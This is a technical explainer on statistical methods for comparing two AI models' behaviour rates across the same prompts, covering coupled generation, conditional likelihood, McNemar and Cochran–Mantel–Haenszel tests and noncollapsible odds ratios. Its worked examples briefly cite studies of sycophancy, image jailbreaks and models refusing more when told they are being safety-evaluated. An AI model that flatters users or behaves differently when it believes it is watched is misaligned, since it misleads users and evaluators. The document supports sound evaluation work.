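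Temperature can reverse the main finding. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise was response noise at a temperature of 0.8 and prompt noise at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. Miller's true-or-false example predicts this shift.

All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so response noise could account for a different share of the variance for behaviours such as deception or flattery. When Pulipaka and colleagues reran sycophancy tests, 29% of pairs of runs got different verdicts, which suggests that response noise is large there too. Two independent runs differ with probability 2p(x)[1 − p(x)], so the response noise of a single arm averaged half of 29%, or 0.145. A yes-or-no score has a variance of at most 0.25, so response noise, including whatever the simulated user contributed, made up at least 58% of the variance in those scores.

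An evaluator can measure the balance between prompt noise and response noise by collecting a few repeats per prompt, but the variance of the averaged differences overstates prompt noise. Even if two models have identical probabilities on every prompt, their averages over five responses will differ by chance, and the variance of those differences will look like prompt noise. Subtracting the estimated V_response/K from the variance of the averaged differences corrects this bias. In Wang's check with five samples per question on MATH500, omitting the correction produced errors of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

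An average also doesn't show how behaviour is spread across prompts. Wang imagines one model that solves every problem 10% of the time and another that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second has a much higher average, but anyone who can check the answers and keep trying will solve everything with the first. Similarly, a model that complies with every harmful request 10% of the time has a lower behaviour rate than one that always complies with half of them, but a persistent attacker will get everything from the first model. Enough averaging can also make a trivial effect, such as a change from 60% to 61%, statistically significant.

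### Giving both models the same random numbers

Averaging over repeated samples for each prompt reduces response noise. Another approach is to use the same random numbers when sampling from both models. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) call this coupled generation in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*.

A model builds its response from pieces of text called tokens, and a sampler picks each one from the model's vocabulary. A common sampler, Gumbel-max, draws a random number for each token in the vocabulary, adds the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. In coupled generation, both models use the same random numbers, so they tend to pick the same token when their probabilities are similar. Each model still produces every response with its usual probability, so coupling doesn't change either model's expected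 behaviour rate.

So far, the covariance between the arms has come only from the prompts, since the responses to any one prompt were independent. Shared random numbers add covariance within each prompt:

variance with independent responses = variance with coupled responses + 2 × average within-prompt covariance

Suppose a prompt calls for a one-token answer, yes or no, and "yes" shows the behaviour. The old model answers "yes" 40% of the time and the new one 30%. If their responses are independent, the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45. If the responses are coupled, the new model answers "yes" only when the old one does. The difference is then −1 in 10% of draws and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. With coupling, the evaluator needs a fifth as many samples for the same precision on that prompt.

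Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the method on computer science questions with one-letter answers. Comparing Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters took 40% fewer samples for the same error, and the reduction reached 75% for the most similar pairs of models. For very different models, there was essentially no reduction. Among pairs of Qwen models, the method reduced the number of samples by at least 10% for about 40% of pairs on these questions, 61% on school mathematics and 32% on HumanEval. The 75% reduction is less useful than it sounds because, with one-letter answers, an evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can read them directly and remove all the response noise.

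The method requires that access, which outside evaluators of commercial models often lack. It also requires the two models to share a vocabulary, since each random number belongs to a particular token. A model and its fine-tuned version normally share one. For other pairs, Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting both models to work character by character, but the conversion relies on approximations that could alter the comparison.

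Long responses are harder to couple. If d is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one model's next-token distribution into the other's, the two models pick the same token with probability at least (1 − d)/(1 + d), according to a result quoted in *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025). But small chances of disagreement add up over many tokens. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026) compared two copies of a model whose calculations differed slightly. Where the choice was random, the copies picked different tokens 1.6% of the time. If that rate were constant, half of all responses would have diverged after about 45 such choices. Fine-tuning would normally change a model more than those slight differences in calculation did.

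After the first disagreement, the models are continuing different texts, so their probabilities may have little in common even though they still receive the same random numbers. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) makes this point with artificial distributions and finds that the choice of sampler matters a great deal. Some samplers line the tokens up in a fixed order and use one random number to pick a point on the line, so a small change near the start moves every later boundary. With a large vocabulary and d = 0.18, two such samplers could agree less than 1% of the time, while the best possible coupling would make them agree 82% of the time. In *Gumbel Substitution*, this kind of sampler more than doubled the rate of disagreement, to 3.7%.

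Setting the same random seed on a commercial service may not reproduce even one model's output. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* cites a test in which 1,000 responses to one prompt at temperature zero included 80 different texts, because server load affected the calculations.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, measured the gain on open-ended answers of up to 768 tokens, comparing a small Qwen model with versions of it trained further with reinforcement learning. Sharing random numbers token by token reduced the standard error from response noise by 12 to 17%, equivalent to needing 23 to 32% fewer samples. Coupling whole responses reduced it by 23 to 28%. In this method, the original model writes a response, and the updated model adopts it with a probability that depends on how likely the updated model was to write the same text itself. If the updated model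 doesn't adopt it, its own response is drawn so that the overall distribution of its responses stays correct.

Coupling whole responses also reduces the judging needed, since identical responses cancel out of the difference and need no score. This applied to 60 to 80% of the distinct responses after 10 steps of training and 6 to 7% after 250 steps. *Fast A/B/n Testing* (2026) extends the idea to several models by linking them in a tree, so that one score can be used for every linked model with the same output.

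How much coupling helps may depend on when in the response the behaviour appears. A refusal often begins in the first few words, before the texts have diverged much, so coupling could help even if the rest of the response is long. It would probably help less with a behaviour that emerges late in a conversation.

Coupling is safe only when the judge scores each response separately. If the judge picks the better of two responses, sharing random numbers changes how often each model wins, and with three or more models it can change their ranking. In one such test by Corvelo Benz and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tied for first place with a compressed copy of itself when responses were independent, but ranked first alone when they were coupled.

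## How does conditional likelihood remove each prompt's own effect?

Subtracting the old model's score from the new one's removes whatever a prompt adds equally to both rates. But an intervention can hardly lower the rate by six points on every prompt, because on many prompts the rate is below 6% to begin with. It is more plausible that the intervention multiplies the odds of the behaviour by a similar factor everywhere, since odds of 1 to 9 and odds of 1 to 999 can both fall to a third of their value. As an equation:

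logit P(behaviour) = α + β × (1 for the new model, 0 for the old)

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. The prompt effect, α, varies by prompt, while the intervention effect, β, is the same for all prompts. The *within-prompt odds ratio* is exp(β). If β is −1.1, the intervention cuts the odds on every prompt to about a third.

With 500 prompts, the equation has 501 unknowns, but the evaluator cares only about β. *Conditional likelihood* estimates β without estimating the 500 prompt effects.

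### Cancelling the prompt effect

Suppose each model gives one response to a prompt. Write a for exp(α), which is the old model's odds of showing the behaviour, and b for exp(β). The new model's odds are then ab. Dividing odds by one plus the odds gives a probability, so the old model shows the behaviour with probability a/(1 + a) and the new one with probability ab/(1 + ab). If the two responses are independent, the probabilities of the two discordant outcomes are:

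only the new model shows it: ab/[(1 + a)(1 + ab)]

only the old model shows it: a/[(1 + a)(1 + ab)]

The denominators are the same. So if exactly one of the two responses shows the behaviour, the probability that it came from the new model is

ab/(ab + a) = b/(1 + b) = exp(β)/[1 + exp(β)]

The prompt effect has cancelled. Two prompts with very different rates show the same thing in numbers, with an odds ratio of one third:

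| | Provocative prompt | Mild prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model's rate** | 50% | 10% |
| **New model's rate** | 25% | 3.6% |
| **Only the new model shows it** | 12.5% | 3.2% |
| **Only the old model shows it** | 37.5% | 9.6% |
| **New model's share of discordant outcomes** | 25% | 25% |

The models disagree four times as often on the provocative prompt, but when they do disagree, the split is one to three on both.

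Prompts on which both models or neither show the behaviour contribute nothing to the estimate of β. Given a total of two or zero, only one outcome is possible, so its conditional probability is 1 whatever β is. Tennenbaum and Kapelner (2026), in *Improved Conditional Logistic Regression using Information in Concordant Pairs with Software*, trace the idea behind conditional likelihood to a 1934 study by Penrose, who separated the effect of parents' age on Down syndrome from other family factors by making comparisons within sets of siblings. Economists and epidemiologists reinvented it in the 1970s.

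The cancellation works only for odds. If an intervention halved the *rate* on every prompt, the ratio of new-only to old-only outcomes would still depend on the prompt's old rate. It would be 0.47 for a prompt with an old rate of 10% and 0.17 for one with an old rate of 80%.

### Sixty discordant prompts

In the 500-prompt example, only the new model showed the behaviour on 15 prompts and only the old model did on 45. Multiplying the conditional probabilities over these 60 prompts gives the conditional likelihood:

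[b/(1 + b)]¹⁵ × [1/(1 + b)]⁴⁵

The conditional likelihood is largest when b/(1 + b) equals the observed share, 15/60. This gives an estimated odds ratio of b = 15/45, or 0.33, which is the ratio of the two discordant counts. Sjölander, Johansson and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of 1:1 Matched Cohort Studies and Twin Studies*, give the standard error of its logarithm as √(1/15 + 1/45), or 0.30. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.19 to 0.60.

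The precision of the odds ratio depends largely on the smaller of the two discordant counts. When Lai and Huang compared two instructions on o4-mini, the discordant counts were 976 and 6. The odds ratio is about 163, but its confidence interval runs from roughly 73 to 363, even though they used 1,825 questions. The standard-error formula is also unreliable when one count is that small. *Classical Methods of Analysis of Matched Data*, a chapter of Breslow and Day's 1980 textbook for the International Agency for Research on Cancer, gives an example with 29 discordant pairs in one direction and 3 in the other. The exact upper limit for that odds ratio is 49.6, whereas the formula gives 31.7.

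*McNemar's test* uses the same two counts to ask whether the intervention had any effect at all. If β is zero, each discordant prompt is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test squares the difference between the counts and divides by their sum:

(45 − 15)²/(45 + 15) = 30²/60 = 15

If there were no effect, a value this large would occur about once in 9,000 comparisons (p = 0.0001). Subtracting 1 from the difference before squaring lowers the statistic to 14 and brings the p-value closer to the exact coin-toss probability. This correction matters more in small samples. For the 22 and 15 discordant items in the Gemma comparison, p is 0.25 without it and 0.32 with it. IARC recommends calculating the exact probability when either count is below ten.

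McNemar's test and the paired standard error nearly always lead to the same conclusion. The six-point fall is 3.9 paired standard errors, and the square root of McNemar's statistic is also 3.9. The methods differ only in that McNemar's test computes the standard error assuming no effect. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* uses McNemar's test for all its comparisons between differently aligned models.

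Leaving out 440 of 500 prompts loses very little information. Even if all prompts had the same α and needed no adjustment, analyzing the full table would be only about 1% more efficient at these rates, by a formula in IARC's *Conditional Logistic Regression for Matched Sets*, another chapter of Breslow and Day's textbook. Tennenbaum and Kapelner recover some information from concordant pairs, but only about the effects of recorded features that differ within a pair, such as the ages of two siblings. In a same-prompt test, the prompt's features are identical in both arms, so they cancel along with α.

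### Why not estimate an intercept for every prompt?

An analyst might instead put all 501 unknowns into an ordinary logistic regression by adding the prompt's identifier as a categorical variable. Most statistical software will fit this model without a warning, but on the 500-prompt table the model gives an odds ratio of 0.11 instead of 0.33.

Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses each α so that the expected number of responses showing the behaviour on that prompt matches the observed number. On a discordant prompt the observed number is one, so the two fitted probabilities have to add up to 1. Their log-odds are then equal and opposite:

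α + β = −α, so α = −β/2

The new model's fitted log-odds on every discordant prompt are therefore α + β = β/2. The regression also matches the new model's total, which is 15 out of 60, or odds of one third. So exp(β/2) = 1/3, and exp(β) = 1/9, or 0.11. (On concordant prompts, α runs off toward plus or minus infinity, which fits the data perfectly and reveals nothing about β.)

The estimated odds ratio is the square of the true one, and adding more prompts, even a million, would not fix this. Each new prompt adds two responses but also another intercept to estimate from them, so the errors in the intercepts never average out. Statisticians call this the *incidental parameters problem*, after work by Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott in 1948. Breslow and Day warn in their chapter that a true odds ratio of 2 will tend to be estimated as 4.

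Fitting an intercept for each person can give a wrong estimate with a confidence interval that excludes the right value. *Analyzing Matched 2 x 2 Tables from all Corners* (Aerts and Molenberghs, 2024) uses a British survey that asked 1,600 people twice whether they approved of the prime minister. Between surveys, 150 people stopped approving and 86 started, an odds ratio of 0.573. With an intercept for each person, the estimate is 0.329, and its 95% interval, from 0.225 to 0.477, excludes the right value of 0.573.

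Sampling more responses to each prompt reduces the bias. According to IARC, with two observations on each side, a true odds ratio of 2 is estimated at about 2.5. With ten on each side, the error is about 4% for a true ratio of 2 and 15% for a true ratio of 10. The bias depends on the number of responses per prompt, not the total. *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (2018) likewise notes that there is no incidental parameters problem if the number of groups is fixed and only the number of observations in each group grows. An evaluator with 20 prompts and 1,000 responses to each prompt in each arm can safely use the ordinary regression.

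### Ten responses per arm

The conditional argument also works with repeat samples. Suppose each model answers one prompt ten times, and the old model shows the behaviour four times and the new model once. We take the total of five occurrences as given and consider how likely each possible split between the two models was.

Every split includes five responses that show the behaviour, so a appears to the fifth power in the probability of each one and cancels as before. What remains is the number of ways to choose the responses, multiplied by one factor of b for each occurrence from the new model:

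P(x from the new model, given 5 in total) = C(10, x) × C(10, 5 − x) × bˣ / (sum of the same expression over all possible x)

C(10, x) is the number of ways to pick x responses out of ten. Statisticians call this the noncentral hypergeometric distribution.

| Occurrences from the new model | Ways | Probability if the odds ratio is 1 | Probability if it is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 252 | 1.6% | 14.2% |
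| **1** | 2,100 | 13.5% | 39.3% |
| 2 | 5,400 | 34.8% | 33.7% |
| 3 | 5,400 | 34.8% | 11.2% |
| 4 | 2,100 | 13.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 252 | 1.6% | 0.1% |

The observed split, with one occurrence from the new model, is about three times as likely under an odds ratio of one third as under no effect. It is most likely under an odds ratio of 0.18, which is slightly closer to 1 than the ratio of the two observed odds, (1/9)/(4/6) = 0.17.

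One prompt is weak evidence, so the analyst multiplies such likelihoods over all prompts and finds the b that maximises the product. That takes a computer. In 1959, before computers were common, Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published an estimator simple enough to work out by hand:

odds ratio = sum of [(new shows it × old does not)/n] / sum of [(old shows it × new does not)/n]

Each term uses the counts for one prompt, and n is the total number of responses to that prompt. The first prompt contributes 1 × 6/20 = 0.30 to the top and 4 × 9/20 = 1.80 to the bottom. Suppose a second, more provocative prompt produces the behaviour nine times out of ten in the old model and seven times out of ten in the new one. This prompt contributes 7 × 1/20 = 0.35 to the top and 9 × 3/20 = 1.35 to the bottom. Together the two prompts give 0.65/3.15, or 0.21.

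The matching test is the *Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test* (CMH). If the intervention has no effect, the new model should produce half of each prompt's occurrences, which is 2.5 on the first prompt and 8 on the second. It produces 1 and 7, a combined shortfall of 2.5. When a prompt has t occurrences among n responses, with half the responses from each arm, the variance of the new model's count is t(n − t)/[4(n − 1)], which is 0.99 for the first prompt and 0.84 for the second. The test statistic is the squared shortfall divided by the total variance, 2.5²/1.83 = 3.4, which gives p = 0.06.

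With one response per arm, the CMH statistic for the 500-prompt table is exactly McNemar's 15, and the Mantel–Haenszel estimate is exactly 15/45.

Breslow and Day, in *Classical Methods of Analysis of Grouped Data*, advise against calculating a log odds ratio for each group (here, each prompt) and averaging the results when there are many small groups. If one model never shows the behaviour on a prompt, that prompt has no usable log odds ratio, and the usual fix, adding one half to every count, produces unacceptable bias. The Mantel–Haenszel estimator works even when some counts are zero, and it approaches the correct value as the number of prompts grows, even if each prompt has few responses.

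### Random prompt effects

Another way to avoid estimating 500 intercepts is to treat them as random draws from a distribution, usually a normal one. The analyst then estimates only β and the distribution's mean and standard deviation. To calculate the likelihood of a prompt's responses, the software averages over the possible values of α, weighted by their probability under the distribution.

This approach assumes that the distribution of α has roughly the chosen shape and that α is unrelated to the arm. Conditional likelihood requires neither assumption. In logs where one model receives more of the provocative prompts, the second assumption fails and the estimate can be badly biased. Sjölander and colleagues point out that this assumption holds by design when every prompt goes to both arms.

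In return, the analyst learns how much prompts differ. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy in models that handle images as well as text, estimated a standard deviation of 1.66 for its items on the log-odds scale. An item one standard deviation above average has about five times the average item's odds of eliciting sycophancy. If the average item elicited it 20% of the time, an item one standard deviation above average would do so 57% of the time, and an item one standard deviation below average 5% of the time. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) found smaller standard deviations, 0.76 and 0.64, in two experiments with image-based jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around a model's refusals).

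With random intercepts, an analyst can also estimate how a feature of the prompt, such as its language, affects the behaviour. Conditional likelihood cannot do this, because such a feature is the same in both arms and cancels, but it can still estimate whether the *intervention's effect* depends on the feature. A random-intercept analysis also uses prompts with a response from only one arm, which contribute nothing to a conditional analysis.

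With one response per arm and no other variables, the choice between conditional likelihood and a random intercept usually doesn't affect the estimate of β. The random-intercept model's estimated odds ratio is also the ratio of the discordant counts, 0.33 in the 500-prompt example, even if the true intercepts aren't normally distributed. Aerts and Molenberghs show an exception. They reversed everyone's answers in the first of the two approval surveys, so that people who approved in one survey now tended to disapprove in the other. A shared intercept can only make two answers more alike, so the software estimated its standard deviation as zero. The estimated odds ratio was 1.76, the same as in an analysis that ignores the pairing, while the ratio of discordant counts was 1.39. An evaluator who sees a standard deviation of zero should therefore check whether the two arms' scores are negatively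 correlated. The two approaches can also give somewhat different answers when there are repeat samples or additional variables.

A third common method, generalized estimating equations (GEE), has no prompt intercepts but allows for correlation among the responses to a prompt when calculating standard errors. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which tests whether models behave differently under evaluation in Indian languages, estimated this correlation at 0.45 for harmful prompts and 0.31 for benign ones. GEE estimates the overall odds ratio, so its result need not match a within-prompt estimate. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies whether models notice that someone else wrote the beginning of their response, includes a similar robustness check. It refits its regressions without the random item intercept, using standard errors that allow for correlated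 responses. The refitted coefficients also need not match the originals, so a smaller one would not by itself mean that the original result was fragile.

For a single comparison between two arms, the conditional estimate is the safer default because it assumes less. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* similarly bases its conclusions on paired tests within prompts and uses the random-intercept regression to summarise them.

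### A study with 120 prompts

*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) used several of these methods on a larger data set. Four models with web search answered 120 questions from imaginary customers looking for an estate agent, car dealer or insurance broker. Each model answered each question five times, giving 2,400 responses in total. The study measured how often each model named an individual professional. Grok 4.5 did so in 38.0% of its responses, Perplexity's Sonar Pro in 34.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 21.8% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 9.3%. The study compared models from different companies rather than one model with and without an intervention, but the statistical problem is the same.

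To test whether the models differed, Żatuchin shuffled the 20 outcomes for each question among the four models, keeping each question's total fixed, and repeated this 20,000 times. If the model made no difference on any question, the real data should look like one of the shuffles. The real differences were large enough to give p < 0.0001. This *within-prompt permutation test* conditions on the same totals as the conditional likelihood. With two models and one response from each, shuffling is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each discordant prompt, which is the exact version of McNemar's test.

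Żatuchin also ran CMH tests on each pair of models. The last column below ignores the questions and uses only each model's total:

| Comparison | Gap (points) | CMH z | z ignoring the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok and Gemini | 28.7 | 13.5 | 11.7 |
| Perplexity and Gemini | 24.7 | 12.3 | 10.4 |
| Grok and GPT | 16.2 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| GPT and Gemini | 12.5 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Perplexity and GPT | 12.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
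| Grok and Perplexity | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Taking the questions into account raised every z-value, by 15 to 25%, though it didn't change which differences were significant at the usual 1.96.

Comparisons between *questions* went the other way. On nine questions that Żatuchin had in both English and a local language, models named someone in 36.7% of the English responses and 15.6% of the others. A test that treats all 360 responses as independent gives p = 0.000007. But each question's wording belongs to only one language, so differences between prompts add noise to this comparison instead of cancelling. After a correction for this, p was 0.074. The 21-point gap between languages was therefore inconclusive, while the 12.5-point gap between GPT and Gemini was not. (The language comparison also had fewer responses.)

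### Independent responses and a common odds ratio

The derivation multiplied the two models' probabilities, which is valid only if their responses are independent given the prompt. Separate calls to two models normally meet this condition. Sharing random numbers between the models violates it, even though doing so improves the estimate of a difference in rates. In the earlier example of coupled generation, the old model answered "yes" 40% of the time and the new one 30%, and the new model answered "yes" only when the old one did. The true odds ratio is 0.64. If the responses were independent, the new model alone would answer "yes" 18% of the time and the old model alone 28%, which also gives a ratio of 0.64. With coupled responses, these rates are 0% and 10%, so the conditional estimate is zero.

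A judge that sees both responses together could create a similar dependence. Sjölander and colleagues prove that, when the intervention has no effect on any pair, the conditional estimate still approaches an odds ratio of 1 even if the two outcomes in a pair are dependent. With one response per arm, McNemar's test can therefore remain valid even when the estimated effect size is wrong. However, if a service stores a response and returns it ten times, the CMH test will count one piece of evidence as ten.

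The other assumption is that β is the same for every prompt. Sjölander and colleagues consider this assumption very strong and probably false to some extent in any real application. If it is false, 0.33 is a weighted average of different odds ratios.

The CMH test depends less on this assumption than the estimate does. *The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test as a test of the average treatment effect* (Glimm, 2026) shows that the numerator of the statistic depends only on the average difference in rates when each group of patients in a clinical trial is split equally between two treatments. With equal splits, the test is valid in large trials for the hypothesis that the average effect is zero, however much the effect varies between groups. With unequal splits, it can reject that hypothesis too often or too rarely, so evaluators should replace failed calls to keep the number of responses to each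 prompt equal between arms.

Repeat samples complicate this result, because Glimm's patients enter the trial independently, whereas an evaluator draws each prompt once and then samples many responses to it. With K responses per arm, the variance in the CMH test includes only 1/(2K − 1) of the variance caused by differences in effect between prompts. This fraction is 1 when K = 1, so McNemar's test applies to new prompts as well, but it falls to 1/19 when K = 10. With the prompt and response noise assumed for the 500-prompt example, the test's standard error would then be about 55% of the correct value for a wider population of prompts. Żatuchin's z-values, which use five responses per model, are likewise better evidence about those 120 questions than about customers' questions in general.

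An analyst with only one response per arm cannot tell whether the odds ratio varies from prompt to prompt. Repeated responses make it possible to compare each prompt's counts with those expected under a common odds ratio, but Breslow and Day caution that this test is unreliable when there are many groups with little data in each. A more practical check is to sort the discordant prompts by a feature such as topic and compare how they split between the arms. Even large differences can be inconclusive. In a cancer study that IARC analyses this way, the discordant pairs split 7 to 1 among younger women (an odds ratio of 7) and 6 to 4 among older women (an odds ratio of 1.5). With only 18 discordant pairs in total, the p-value for the difference between the odds ratios is 0.44.

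## What does a within-prompt odds ratio say about the overall change?

In the 500-prompt table, the within-prompt odds ratio is 0.33 but the overall odds ratio is 0.66. Both are correct. Cutting a prompt's odds to a third changes its behaviour rate a lot if the rate starts near 50%, but hardly at all if it starts near 0% or 100%. The overall odds ratio includes the prompts that hardly change, so it is closer to 1.

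The following mix of prompts would produce the table on average, with an odds ratio of one third on every prompt:

| Prompts | Old rate | New rate | Both show it | Only old | Only new | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | near 100% | near 100% | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 50% | 25% | 15 | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| 335 | near 0% | near 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 335 |

On one of the 335 prompts, the old model's odds might be 1 to 100,000. A third of that is 1 to 300,000, and no ordinary test would detect the difference. The whole six-point fall comes from the 120 prompts on which the rate halves. (Other mixes fit equally well. For example, the rate could fall from 75% to 50% on 120 prompts, with 15 prompts near 100% and 365 near 0%.)

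The within-prompt odds ratio of 0.33 and the overall odds ratio of 0.66 give about equally strong evidence of an effect, even though 0.33 is further from 1. Sjölander and colleagues give a standard error for the overall odds ratio that accounts for the pairing. The resulting 95% confidence interval is 0.54 to 0.82, compared with 0.19 to 0.60 for the within-prompt odds ratio. On the log scale, the overall estimate is 3.9 standard errors from no effect and the within-prompt estimate is 3.7. Sjölander and colleagues prove that tests of no effect based on the two odds ratios agree in large samples.

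### Noncollapsibility without confounding

Suppose half the prompts start at 90% and half at 10%, and the intervention cuts the odds to a third on all of them:

| | Old rate | New rate | Change in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Half the prompts** | 90% | 75% | −15.0 | 0.33 |
| **The other half** | 10% | 3.6% | −6.4 | 0.33 |
| **All prompts** | 50% | 39.3% | −10.7 | 0.65 |

Both models answer the same prompts, so there is no confounding. The overall change in the rate is the plain average of the changes in the two halves. The overall ratio of rates, 0.79, is also an average of the ratios in the two halves, 0.83 and 0.36, weighted by the old rates. But the odds ratio is 0.33 in each half and 0.65 overall, so the overall value cannot be a weighted average of the values in the halves. Statisticians call the odds ratio *noncollapsible* for this reason. Greenland and colleagues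 give an example in which a treatment raises the odds of a response by 167% in each half of a population and by 125% in the population as a whole.

The overall odds ratio compares average rates, and the old average here is 50%. The prompts themselves start at 90% or 10%. When their odds drop to a third, their rates fall by less than the 25 points that a prompt starting at 50% would lose. The average therefore falls by only 10.7 points, which is a modest change in the odds when the starting rate is 50%.

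*Making apples from oranges* points out that the same thing happens in an ideal randomised trial, however large. In its example, a treatment multiplies everyone's odds of the outcome by ten, and people's log-odds without treatment are spread evenly from −10 to 10. Most people are almost certain to have the outcome or almost certain not to, so the overall rate rises only from 50% to about 61.5%, an overall odds ratio of 1.6.

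The gap between the two odds ratios depends on how much prompts differ and how large the effect is. In simulations, *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* found that the gap grew with both and disappeared when either was zero. Kartsonaki and Cox (2020), in *Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes*, give an approximation for prompt effects that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ on the log-odds scale:

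log of overall odds ratio ≈ log of within-prompt odds ratio / √(1 + 0.37σ²)

*Talked Out of the Truth* estimated a σ of 1.66 for its sycophancy items, and at that value a within-prompt odds ratio of 0.33 corresponds to an overall odds ratio of about 0.46. At the σ of 0.76 from one of the image-jailbreak experiments, the same within-prompt ratio corresponds to an overall ratio of 0.37. The 500-prompt example would need a σ of about 4 because so few of its prompts have rates in the middle of the range.

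When every prompt has the same odds ratio, the overall odds ratio is never further from 1 than that shared value. A within-prompt odds ratio from one study is therefore not comparable with an overall odds ratio from another, even if the intervention and the kind of prompt are the same. An analyst could convert one into the other using an estimate of σ, but Kartsonaki and Cox expect such adjustments to be quite fragile.

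The within-prompt and overall odds ratios are nearly equal if the behaviour is rare on *every* prompt, since odds and rates are then almost the same. A low average rate does not guarantee this. If 2% of prompts have a rate of 50% and the rest never elicit the behaviour, the average is 1%. Cutting the odds on those prompts to a third lowers their rate to 25%, so the overall odds ratio is 0.50 rather than 0.33.

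### When the effect varies by prompt

So far every prompt has had the same odds ratio. Suppose instead that it varies, and that the evaluator takes one response per arm and divides the two discordant counts as before. As the number of prompts grows, Sjölander and colleagues show, the result approaches

average of q(x)[1 − p(x)] / average of p(x)[1 − q(x)]

where p(x) and q(x) are the old and new models' rates on prompt x. The top is the chance that only the new model shows the behaviour, and the bottom is the chance that only the old one does. Subtracting the bottom from the top leaves the average of q(x) − p(x). The ratio is therefore below 1 exactly when the average rate has fallen, however much the effect varies.

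The size of the within-prompt odds ratio is harder to interpret. The ratio is an average of the odds ratios for individual prompts, each weighted by p(x)[1 − q(x)]. A prompt whose rate falls from 50% to 25% gets a weight of 0.375, while one whose rate falls from 3% to 1% gets about 0.03, even though their odds ratios are nearly the same. The weights also depend on the effect itself. If two prompts start at 50%, one that falls to 10% gets nine times the weight of one that rises to 90%. Sjölander and colleagues conclude that this average has no simple interpretation, whereas the overall odds ratio still describes the effect on a defined population.

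Other ways of averaging can even reverse the direction. Suppose an intervention raises the rate from 1% to 2% on nine tenths of prompts and lowers it from 60% to 40% on the rest:

| | Old | New | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90% of prompts** | 1% | 2% | 2.02 |
| **10% of prompts** | 60% | 40% | 0.44 |
| **Average rate** | 6.9% | 5.8% | 0.83 |

The average rate falls by 1.1 points, and the ratio of discordant counts would approach 0.75. But averaging the prompts' log odds ratios would give an odds ratio of 1.74, which looks like an increase. A regression that lets the intervention's effect vary randomly between prompts is designed to estimate this kind of average.

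*Effect modification and non-collapsibility together may lead to conflicting treatment decisions* (Phillippo, Remiro-Azócar and colleagues, 2025) describes the same conflict in medicine. Averaging the individual effects and comparing the average event rates measure different things, and they can rank treatments differently when effects vary. Choosing one treatment for everyone may then either give most patients the treatment that is worse for them or lead to more bad outcomes in total. In the example above, the intervention makes things worse on a typical prompt but reduces the total number of bad responses. A developer who wants fewer bad responses should adopt it, unless they can apply it only to the prompts where it helps.

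### Opposite effects that cancel

An intervention can change behaviour on every prompt and leave no trace in the total. Suppose it lowers the rate from 50% to 20% on 250 prompts about health and raises it from 20% to 50% on 250 about money. The expected discordant counts are:

| | Only old | Only new | Ratio (new/old) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Health** | 100 | 25 | 0.25 |
| **Money** | 25 | 100 | 4 |
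| **All prompts** | 125 | 125 | 1 |

Both models have an average rate of 35%, the estimated odds ratio is 1, and McNemar's statistic is zero. More prompts in the same proportions would only make the evaluator more confident in the correct conclusion that the average effect is zero.

To test whether the effect differs between topics, the analyst compares the logarithms of the two ratios. They differ by log 4 − log 0.25 = 2.77, which is nearly nine times the standard error of √(1/100 + 1/25 + 1/25 + 1/100) = 0.32. Finding a significant effect for health but not for money would not show that the effects differ, because two groups with the same effect can easily fall on different sides of the significance threshold.

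This test needs a recorded feature that separates the prompts. If nobody knows which feature matters, repeat samples can help. Suppose each arm has ten responses for each prompt. The evaluator can use five from each arm to sort the prompts by whether the rate seems to rise or fall, then use the other five to measure the effect in each group. If the evaluator used all ten for both steps, they would find rising and falling groups even if the intervention did nothing.

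Evaluators can also use repeat samples to rule out a common odds ratio. If the odds ratio is one third for every prompt, no prompt's rate can fall by more than 26.8 points. If the average fall is six points, the variance of the effect across prompts (prompt noise) then cannot exceed 0.0125. The planning example for the 500 prompts used prompt noise of 0.0264, so an evaluator who found that much could rule out a common odds ratio of one third.

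An effect can be constant on one scale and vary on another. In the example with prompts at 90% and 10%, the odds ratio was constant, but the rate changed by 15 points on one half and 6.4 on the other. A report of variation should therefore give both arms' rates in each group, the discordant counts, and an interval for the difference between groups. It should also identify the groups the evaluator chose before seeing the results, as in the CONSORT (2025) checklist for reporting subgroup analyses in randomised trials.

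### Pooled odds ratios in the Indic-language study

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, from October 2026, contains real examples of effects that cancel. It tested four open-weight models on 199 harmful prompts in English and five Indic languages, with and without a note saying the conversation was a formal safety evaluation. The note raised the refusal rate in all 24 combinations of model and language, by 13.8 percentage points on average.

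The study also estimated how the language of the prompt affects refusal. It fitted generalized estimating equations, which give overall odds ratios, first for each model and then for all four together. These are the odds of refusing a harmful prompt relative to English:

| | Kannada | Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-3-27B** | 5.31 | 3.55 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 0.64 | 0.60 |
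| **Sarvam-M** | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| **All four models** | 0.97 | 0.90 |

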